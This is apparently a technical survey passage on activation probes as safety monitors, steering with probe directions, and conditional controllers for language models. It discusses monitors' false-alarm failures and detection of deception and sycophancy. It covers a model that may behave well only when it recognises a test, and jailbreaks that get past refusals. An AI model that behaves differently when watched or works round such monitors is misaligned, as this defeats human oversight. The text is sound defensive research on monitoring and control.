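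When the calibration cases don't match those in use, new harmless cases raise more alarms than the budget allows, by a larger margin than chance can explain. For planted instructions, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with a 10% budget. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The text monitor exceeded its budget by even more, so the cause was probably a difference between the two sets of cases rather than anything specific to activations.

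Tehabsim and colleagues produced such a mismatch on purpose. They set a 5% threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. They then set a new threshold on other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the results for linear probes.

| Target model | False alarms on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
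|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With the Dolly threshold, the probes seemed to catch most attacks, but only because they flagged 12% to 20% of ordinary prompts. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could explain a rate of only up to about 9%. The probes had also been trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they may have given such prompts unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low. But a simple text monitor with no training on Dolly also exceeded its false-alarm budget on all four models, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on another, though not perfectly. Operators should therefore calibrate on harmless cases from the traffic they expect and keep measuring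 the false-alarm rate after deployment.

A monitor can stay within its false-alarm budget overall but exceed it for some users. At the 5% budget, Gao's text monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases with planted instructions but in 14.3% of those that used the messaging program Slack. However, there were only two false alarms, both in Slack. To certify a 5% budget for one group with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 59 harmless cases from that group. To certify it for four groups at once, dividing the 5% risk of error equally among them, the operator needs at least 86 from each.

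## Steering with the directions that probes find

An operator can respond to an alarm by stopping the answer or sending it for review. Steering the model along a probe's direction could correct the answer instead, but the directions that detect behaviours best are often weak at changing them, and steering usually has more side effects than a well-written prompt.

As a formula, the simplest steering rule is:

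h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction, and the coefficient c sets the strength and sign of the push. If v is the difference of means d, then c = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour ("off") exactly onto the average with it ("on"). A classifier's direction w usually runs at an angle to d, so no multiple of it can do this. Its length can still be set so that the average "off" activation ends up with the same classifier score as the average "on" activation:

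v = w × (w·d) / (w·w)

In the two-coordinate example from the discussion of probes, d was (2, 1) and the logistic regression direction was (2, 0.25), so v ≈ (2.09, 0.26). Adding v to the "off" average of (0, 0) gives a score of 4.25, the same as for (2, 1).

### Why a good detector may steer badly

Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when a model is about to lie and 0 when it is not, plus an amount that depends on how formal the text is. The second coordinate is that amount alone. Formality makes the first coordinate an unreliable sign of lying, but subtracting the second coordinate leaves exactly 1 or 0, so the best classifier has the direction (1, −1). If lies and honest answers are equally formal on average, the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering along the difference of means leaves formality unchanged, but steering along the classifier's direction also changes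 formality, because it moves the second coordinate, which the classifier uses only to cancel noise.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the general relation between a probe's weights and d, the difference between the mean activations with and without the behaviour. If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best classifier for detecting the behaviour has weights w = Σ⁻¹d. Multiplying w by the covariance of all the activations gives a multiple of d.

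The difference of means may not steer well either. If lies were also more formal on average, d would include formality, and steering along it would change both honesty and formality.

Researchers noticed early on that reading and steering differ. As Bajwa and Poesio recount, the 2023 work on inference-time intervention compared three kinds of direction for making answers more truthful, and the difference of means clearly beat logistic regression. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark also found that difference-of-means directions steered better, this time using true and false statements. These directions classified statements less accurately than logistic regression on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, but about equally well on models with 13 and 70 billion.

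### Three behaviours in one model

Because these earlier results came from different models, behaviours and measures, Bajwa and Poesio tested detection and steering together on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy. In their sycophancy examples, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the assistant either repeats it or gives the correct answer. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a true claim, so a probe that detects only agreement would wrongly label these replies sycophantic.

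The researchers trained four probes by pairing difference of means and logistic regression with either last-token or mean pooling. They also trained a fifth probe that learns its pooling weights together with a logistic regression. The table shows the probes' AUROCs on data that differ from the training examples: scripted lies, real conversations with high or low stakes, and claims about arithmetic.

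| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean pooling | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean pooling | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression with mean pooling best detects deception and high stakes, while difference of means on the last token best detects sycophancy. The deception scores combine two test sets. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on 54 examples in which honest and deceptive answers use identical words, but the best score on 742 role-play examples was 0.706.

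For steering, the researchers left out the two last-token probes and pushed five neighbouring layers at once, using a separate direction for each layer. They measured the effect in two ways. In the first, the model reads a transcript without the behaviour while the software steers the transcript's tokens. It then answers a question such as whether the assistant was deceptive. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is:

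effect = (D for steered "off" transcripts − D for "off" transcripts) / (D for "on" transcripts − D for "off" transcripts)

If D is −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.2 for steered honest ones, steering raises D by 0.4, which is half the 0.8 gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, so the effect is 0.5. The table shows this effect at a coefficient of 2, again on new kinds of data.

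| Steering direction | Deception (role-play) | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, mean pooling | 0.35 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression, mean pooling | 0.04 | 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

By this measure, logistic regression detects best and difference of means steers best for deception and high stakes, as expected, but the reverse is true for sycophancy. On the 54 identically worded examples, steering towards deception with the mean-pooled logistic regression direction made the model less likely to call the transcript deceptive.

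The sycophancy data may explain that reversal. The replies follow a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a correct one mainly in its last word. Mean pooling averages that word with all the words the replies share, while attention pooling can learn to give it more weight. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer. The last-token direction, which detected sycophancy best, might also have steered well, but the researchers did not try steering with it.

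The best layers for reading and steering also differed. Of the model's 32 layers, the researchers read deception at layer 12, high stakes at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19. Steering worked best on the block of layers 11–15 for deception and the block of layers 6–10 for the other two. This is probably because a probe can use everything the model has computed so far, while steering can affect only later computation. A developer who steers at the layer with the best probe may therefore be intervening too late.

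### When the two steering measures disagree

The second measure uses text that the model writes under steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 responses for each direction and coefficient from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. By this measure, steering had much less effect on new kinds of data. In the high-stakes conversations, steering with the difference of means at a coefficient of 2 moved the model's judgement by more than the whole gap, but the rated urgency of its responses rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts like the training data, rated urgency rose from 4.08 to 7.54.

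For sycophancy, the measures moved in opposite directions. Steering with the difference of means at a coefficient of 1 had an effect of −0.92 on the model's judgement, but it raised the rated sycophancy of the model's responses from 1.04 to 9.42 and lowered their coherence from 8.17 to 4.17. At a coefficient of 2, coherence fell to 1, the lowest possible rating, and the responses were no longer sycophantic.

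An operator who wants to change what users receive should give more weight to the generated text. In the role-play scenarios, logistic regression raised rated deception slightly more than the difference of means did, which weakens the evidence for the split. At a coefficient of 1, the rating rose from 6.71 to 7.88 with logistic regression and to 7.12 with the difference of means. With 24 responses per condition, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers also did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

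The scaling may also have favoured the difference of means. When directions are scaled to match average scores, those at a larger angle to d get a shorter push. Logistic regression may therefore have steered less partly because it moved the activations less, which would also explain why it usually did less damage to coherence. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers using the difference of means. They tested only whether steering could add a behaviour, whereas a safety system would more often need to remove one.

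### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the scaling problem by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model equally. Their measure of disturbance is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They also tested a range of directions between the classifier and the difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

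Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the direction depend less on the scatter within each group. In the two-coordinate example, with variances of 1 and 4, λ = 0 gives the classifier's direction, (2, 0.25). Setting λ to 2.5, the average variance, gives roughly the direction (2, 0.54), and a very large λ gives the difference of means, (2, 1).

The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Detection was best when λ was about equal to the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the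 difference of means as the best detection direction was.

How well the detector's direction steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But that gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering. These results are stronger evidence of a split between detection and steering than Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, but they don't identify one direction that will always steer best.

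### Signals that are easy to read but change little

In the clearest failures, a signal is nearly perfect for detection but has almost no influence on the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B with questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But steering along the difference between their mean activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

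The difference of means succeeded in earlier experiments, but those compared different groups. Here, the researchers averaged activations for two kinds of question, not two kinds of response, so the resulting direction can represent "this name is invented" without representing "decline to answer". A developer who wants to change a response should therefore build the direction from examples in which the response differs.

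The same direction can sometimes both detect a behavior and change it. The same model normally wrapped JSON, a structured data format, in markup for displaying code. A direction built from the output weights for the two possible opening tokens could detect which format the model would use, and adding it removed the markup from every test response. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between two directions does not reliably predict whether steering will work. In Gemma-2-2B, a direction for detecting invented names and one for refusing were about 83° apart. The angle was similar in Llama-3.2-1B, yet that model refused every question about an invented name without any steering. A developer therefore has to test the intervention to find out whether it works.

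Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar gap for a model's uncertainty about its next token. They measured the uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. They grouped activations from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of the model's output and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so entropy was easy to read from the activations.

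The researchers then pushed activations towards the average for each level of entropy, from 0 to 0.93. The model's output entropy changed by only 0.04 in conversations and 0.06 on web text, whereas it should have changed by about 0.93 if the model used this representation to set its uncertainty. The model may compute this signal without later layers using it much.

Steering with a related signal, the surprise of a token, did have an effect. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token, so a token with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Steering towards activations typical of surprising tokens made the model less certain about the next token, and steering towards those typical of unsurprising tokens made it more certain. Output entropy changed by about as much as the researchers were trying to change surprise. The comparison with the entropy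 test is not exact, because they steered more layers in this test with a weaker push at each, but the difference in effect is large. A monitor could use either signal, but only surprise looks useful for control.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A direction that changes behaviour is worth using only if it has some advantage over simpler methods. The benchmark AxBench (Wu et al., early 2025) tests whether methods can make a model bring any of 500 concepts into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the question and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the benchmark's original scores alongside those of its own method.

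| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In the original comparison, prompting scored three to four times as high as steering with the difference of means. Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the reason by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering gives every token the same push. Their method therefore calculates a strength for each token from its activation:

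h′ = h + α × ReLU(w·h + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The researchers train w, b and z to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt causes. This approach beat prompting on AxBench, but its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller model.

The all-layer version trained to predict the desired text beat prompting on answer-format instructions for only one of four models. Some of these instructions, such as "include two sections", specify a number, which a single fixed direction cannot express. Using a single-layer version together with prompting raised accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points over prompting alone, while coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

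Fine-tuning has received less attention as an alternative to steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that studies mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 methods, including both kinds of fine-tuning, and measures many more side effects than AxBench does, such as changes in mathematics, factual knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

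On both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects on average. Heyman and Vandeputte's method expressed the concept much more strongly than prompting, so its higher AxBench score reflects a real improvement, but AxBench does not measure most of the method's side effects. The average gives eleven kinds of side effect equal weight, so an operator who cares about only a few of them could reach a different conclusion.

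The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The results for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts, while the other results cover 50.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
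|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning also made answers less relevant, so this problem is not unique to steering. The difference of means produced only a small gain and the largest loss of fluency in the table. Yang and colleagues also steered along the directions of trained linear probes, but their published comparison for this model does not include these results. It omits methods whose overall score improved by less than 0.1.

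These tests cover two fairly small models, and most involve getting the model to produce a particular topic or style. Prompting may have a smaller advantage over steering when the aim is to suppress a behaviour that the model already conceals or that an attacker's text encourages. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks.

### Side effects and uneven results

Steering strength can be adjusted, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, stronger steering generally did more damage as well as expressing the concept more. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from the particular direction rather than from just any small disturbance.

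A direction can keep its intended effect on new inputs while its side effects grow. When Yang and colleagues changed the language of the prompts, steering with the difference of means strengthened the concept almost as much as before but reduced fluency more than twice as much. A developer who checks only the intended effect would miss the greater loss of fluency.

The same steering can also affect some answers much more than others. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they did not know the answer to a factual question. The share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" or similar rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among those that it repeated in at least four of five further attempts. Steering also made the models decline 1% to 7% of the questions that they had answered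 correctly.

Steering for a harmless goal can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, as Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found.

A single success rate misses most of these problems. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes six checks:

- how close the intervention brings the model to the target
- whether the opposite push reverses the effect
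- whether the effect grows steadily with strength
- whether feedback on the output can be used to adjust the strength
- how much unrelated behaviour changes
- whether the intervention works on new prompts

Bajwa and Poesio's difference-of-means direction for sycophancy fails the third check, because its effect on the model's judgement was 0.22 at a coefficient of 0.5, −0.92 at 1 and 0.40 at 2. An operator could not safely change the strength of that intervention without testing each setting.

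### Steering evaluation awareness in audits

Side effects matter less when no user receives the steered model's answers. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researcher Nanda (2025) describes how Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's evaluations had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

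Anthropic's researchers took the difference in a model's activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. According to Nanda, this seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as an evaluation, so the researchers could rerun their tests. Nanda stresses that the method was simpler than trying to work out the model's whole internal mechanism.

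Steering suits this task better than live control because the auditors can try several steering strengths, discard incoherent answers and compare the steered model with the original. A prompt would be a weaker alternative, because telling the model that the situation is real might itself lead it to respond as if it were being tested.

If a steered model behaves badly, it may be behaving as it would outside a test, or the steering may have directly weakened its refusals. Auditors can repeat the evaluation with random directions that disturb the model equally to see how much of the bad behaviour comes from disturbance alone, but this would not show whether the chosen direction also affects refusals. If the steered model behaves well, auditors need evidence that it no longer recognises the test, because it may only have stopped mentioning it. One possible check is to read a natural language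 autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations.

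## Letting a controller decide when and how to intervene

In live use, unlike in an audit, steering every answer would expose every user to the side effects, including the large majority whose requests need no correction. A controller can limit the damage by intervening only when the activations suggest a problem. However, even an accurate detector can trigger interventions that make the system perform worse overall.

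### The control loop

A controller repeats four steps while the model generates:

1. It reads activations from one or more layers, for the prompt, the newest token or a window of recent tokens.
2. It turns them into one or more scores, using a probe, a direction or a set of features.
3. It chooses an action: let the model continue, steer it, ask the user for missing information, refuse, stop the answer, or escalate the case to a stronger monitor or a person.
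4. It carries out the action and, if generation continues, reads again.

Steering at one token can change both the text that follows and the stored results that later tokens use, so the next score depends partly on the earlier steering. This lets a controller stop steering once the score returns to an acceptable range. But steering along the same direction that the controller reads improves the score whether or not the text improves, so an operator also needs to check the text in a way that doesn't rely on that score.

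### A switch for refusals

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds a switch to ordinary steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one direction, c, to recognise harmful requests and another, v, to push the model towards refusing:

h′ = h + f(s) × α × v

Here s is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c, α is the strength of the intervention, and f(s) is a switch that equals 1 if s falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. A search over the training prompts selects the layer, the threshold, and whether high or low similarity turns the switch on. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the switch turned on when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

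Hermes 2 Pro originally refused 19.3% of 450 harmful test prompts, and CAST raised this to 83.3%. Refusals of 500 harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Steering without the switch made models refuse both kinds of prompt much more often. Operators can also combine several conditions with "or", or reverse a condition, for example so that the model answers only health questions.

The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so this test doesn't show how the switch treats other ordinary requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tried CAST on mathematics problems. Most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, and accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks dropped to 0% for every model tested.

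Lee and colleagues describe a switch that could also respond to text the model generates. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), however, their implementation checks the condition only while processing the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the push, once on, stays on for the whole answer. This version of CAST therefore can't respond to a change in the middle of an answer. In the 2025 study's tests on toxic text, the switch often never came on.

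A controller may correctly detect a harmful request and still fail to make the model refuse it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested CAST on three kinds of jailbreak. CAST detected the harmful requests, but its steering produced repetitive text instead of refusals. The judge counted this text as compliance, so the reported attack success rate was 100%, even though the text was useless to an attacker. The study also tested a method that reads and steers the refusal direction where the model's blocks write it into the residual stream. This method reduced successful attacks much more than CAST did, without increasing refusals of harmless prompts.

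### Correcting only the shortfall

CAST steers with the same strength whether an activation is just past the threshold or far beyond it. Activation capping changes the activation only as much as needed to bring it back to the threshold. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies capping to a direction that separates a model's default helpful-assistant character from the other roles it can play.

Models can drift along this direction without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, so checking only at the start of a conversation would not be enough.

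Capping sets a minimum position τ along the direction v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (1, 0) and the minimum τ = 2. An activation at (3, 1) is above the minimum along v, so capping leaves it unchanged. One at (0.5, 3) falls short by 1.5, so capping moves it to (2, 3). The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions along v across a large set of responses, which was close to the assistant's average. They had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects: 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

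The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in the two models for which they report its effect, without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks successful. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same measures, so results on new tests could be somewhat worse.

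A model's position only roughly predicts harm. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but demons give more harmful answers. Capping pulls both back toward the assistant, so it might also weaken harmless role-play, which the four benchmarks don't measure.

### Choosing which coordinates to change

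A controller can also limit the push to part of the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates for each coordinate:

h′ = h + α × g(h) × (a ⊙ b(h) ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and g(h) is the overall switch, from CAST or a similar method. The fixed gate a is 1 for coordinates that reliably distinguish unwanted text from wanted text in the training examples, and 0 for the rest. With 700 examples of each kind, a coordinate gets a 1 if its own AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

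The gate b(h) changes from token to token. For each coordinate, it uses two bell curves, one for values in wanted text and one for values in unwanted text, and opens only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. If a coordinate averages 0 in harmless text and 2 in toxic text, with equal spread, the controller changes it only when it is above 1.

The table shows the share of continuations that a classifier judged toxic.

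| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with fixed gate | 2.78% | 3.20% |
| CAST with changing gate | 3.06% | 2.16% |
| CAST with both gates | 2.14% | 2.12% |

The gates helped even more when a probe served as the overall switch and scaled the push by its score. On Gemma, toxicity then fell from 3.52% to 0.48%, with the same limit on the loss of general ability. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the changing gate. With CAST, this holds for Qwen, but on Gemma the fixed gate alone helped slightly more.

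The results suggest that some individual coordinates are informative in these two models, although a transformer's design gives no coordinate a special meaning. Switching off some of a vector's coordinates also changes its direction, so the gated push may have a different effect from the original, and a developer should test it.

### Feedback over the course of an answer

A controller that looks only at the current token can't distinguish a brief lapse from steady drift. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller a memory and uses it to decide which tokens to steer. The steering strength stays fixed, and an operator sets a budget for the share of tokens steered.

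At token t, the controller measures the activation's position sₜ along the desired direction, in standard deviations from its usual value. It compares this with a target s* and updates a running average of the shortfall:

eₜ = s* − sₜ

mₜ = (1 − β)mₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂mₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

It then steers the token with probability pₜ. Here is an example with s* = 0, β = 0.5, p₀ = 0.3, κ₁ = 0.2 and κ₂ = 0.4.

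| Token | Position s | Shortfall e | Running average m | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

The shortfall is the same at the second and third tokens, but the probability rises between them because the model has stayed behind target. The probability is still above 0.30 at the fourth token, even though the model is back on target.

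The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity or towards expressing fear or sadness. When only a few tokens could be steered, the feedback controller changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. For the two emotions, steering about half of the tokens achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

They also checked how steering away from toxicity affected Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions. The table shows how often two judges preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one. It also gives perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model.

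| Method | Tokens steered | Preferred by GPT-5-mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | – | – | 23.0 |
| Every token | 100% | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Random tokens | 50% | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| Tokens furthest from target, no memory | 50% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| Feedback with memory | 50% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

Most of the improvement in quality comes from choosing tokens by their position, since the version without memory does about as well. Memory matters more when the controller can steer only a few tokens.

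Feedback can also make a system unstable if each correction overshoots and causes a larger one in the opposite direction. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that their controller avoids this under a simple model of how the position responds to steering:

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)b + g × (1 if token t was steered, otherwise 0) + noise

Here φ is the share of the position that carries over to the next token, b is where the model settles without steering, and g is the effect of one push. The proof assumes that these numbers are constant, that the noise averages zero and has limited variance, and that pₜ never reaches its limits of 0 and 1. The controller is then stable if φ − gκ₁ is at least 0 and less than 1, and if gκ₂ is below a bound that depends on β. On average, the shortfall settles at a fixed value, which is usually not zero:

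final shortfall = [(1 − φ)(s* − b) − gp₀] / [1 − φ + g(κ₁ + κ₂)]

With φ = 0.5, b = −1, g = 1 and the settings from the example, the final shortfall is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Without the memory term, it would be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The assumption of a constant g is doubtful. According to the paper itself, choosing which tokens to steer helps because steering affects some tokens more than others. The proof also covers only the position along the steering direction, so it cannot guarantee that the text becomes less toxic.

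### Rules that link concepts to actions

All of these controllers choose only whether, where or how much to steer. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can take different actions depending on what it detects. A small recurrent network reads the outputs of the attention layers and detects 23 concepts, such as making a threat, building trust or handling payment details. Operators write rules that combine these concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and attach an action to each rule: stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or steer it.

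The rule for phishing, for example, applies if the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click on something, asking them to provide something, or dealing with personal information. When a rule applies, the operator can see which concepts triggered it and at which tokens. Changing a rule doesn't require retraining the network if the network already detects the concepts the rule needs.

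On nine kinds of misuse, such as romance scams and racist content, the rules averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on Mistral-7B and almost never flagged harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse instead of concepts averaged 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations, while CAST's condition flagged 60% of them. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made the task easier.

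The system flagged 8.8% of the conversations in one existing collection and 0.8% in the other. One reason for the false alarms may be that a rule usually looks for its concepts anywhere in the conversation. If the model writes a birthday invitation and later tells the user to click on "Settings", the phishing rule applies. Checking a shorter stretch of the conversation would prevent some of these false alarms but could miss scams that develop slowly.

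The detector added less than 1% to the time per token. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection, so their results don't show whether the actions would work.

### Whether the controller has enough information

A controller that reads only a few features may be unable to choose well, however good its rules are. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate this problem from poor rules and poor training. Their controller chooses whether to ask for clarification, decline or assist. Each response receives a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the researchers compare the average loss of four controllers:

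- the best controller with full information about the request, the policy and the evidence
- the best possible controller that sees only the selected features
- the best controller that uses those features and an allowed kind of rule, such as a linear one
- the controller that training actually produces

Three gaps measure the increase in loss from each controller to the next. The information gap comes from giving the controller only the features, the rule gap from restricting its rules, and the fitting gap from imperfect training.

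The table shows the average losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to an automatic judge. Each selected sparse autoencoder feature is recorded only as active or inactive.

| Controller | 2 features, layer 17 | 16 features, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Best possible rule | 0.494 | 0.398 |
| Best allowed rule | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Trained rule | 0.541 | 0.466 |

With two features, most of the extra loss is an information gap of 0.156, which better training cannot reduce. With 16 features, the information gap is 0.060 and the rule gap is 0.047. Letting the rule use pairs of features in combination cuts the rule gap to 0.007.

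Li and Shen illustrate the information gap with two requests to another model, SmolLM2. Both come under the same policy, and both selected features are off in each case, so the controller cannot tell them apart. Human raters' scores give these losses:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
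| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the first request and decline the second, for an average loss of (0.000 + 0.100)/2 = 0.050. If it must treat both alike, it does best by declining, for an average loss of 0.3125. The information gap is therefore 0.2625. Choosing at random would not help, because the expected loss would be a weighted average of the three actions' average losses. The researchers selected this pair after inspecting the data, so it shows how a gap arises but not how large gaps usually are.

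The larger human-rated tests give a better idea of the size of the gap in loss. On 96 SmolLM2 cases from policy areas not used to select the features, the gaps were 0.1166 and 0.1082 for two separately trained autoencoders. On 80 other cases, some from areas used in the selection, they were 0.0345 and 0.0353. In all four tests, the controller received the policy text and two on/off features. The loss combines safety with usefulness and other qualities, so a gap of 0.1166 does not mean that 11.66% more responses were unsafe.

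The activations may still contain the necessary information despite these gaps. Two on/off features can distinguish four groups of cases, and choosing between three actions requires only three groups, so a better pair could in principle be enough. The researchers ranked the features individually rather than looking for the best pair. The autoencoder may also have lost information, or the researchers may have lost it when they reduced each feature's strength to on or off. The result is a reason to test a narrow interface before building a controller on it.

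Adding features reduced the gaps, and many disappeared with larger sets of up to 64 features. But a zero gap can be misleading, because if every test case has its own combination of features, a lookup table can assign each one the best action and still be unable to handle a new case.

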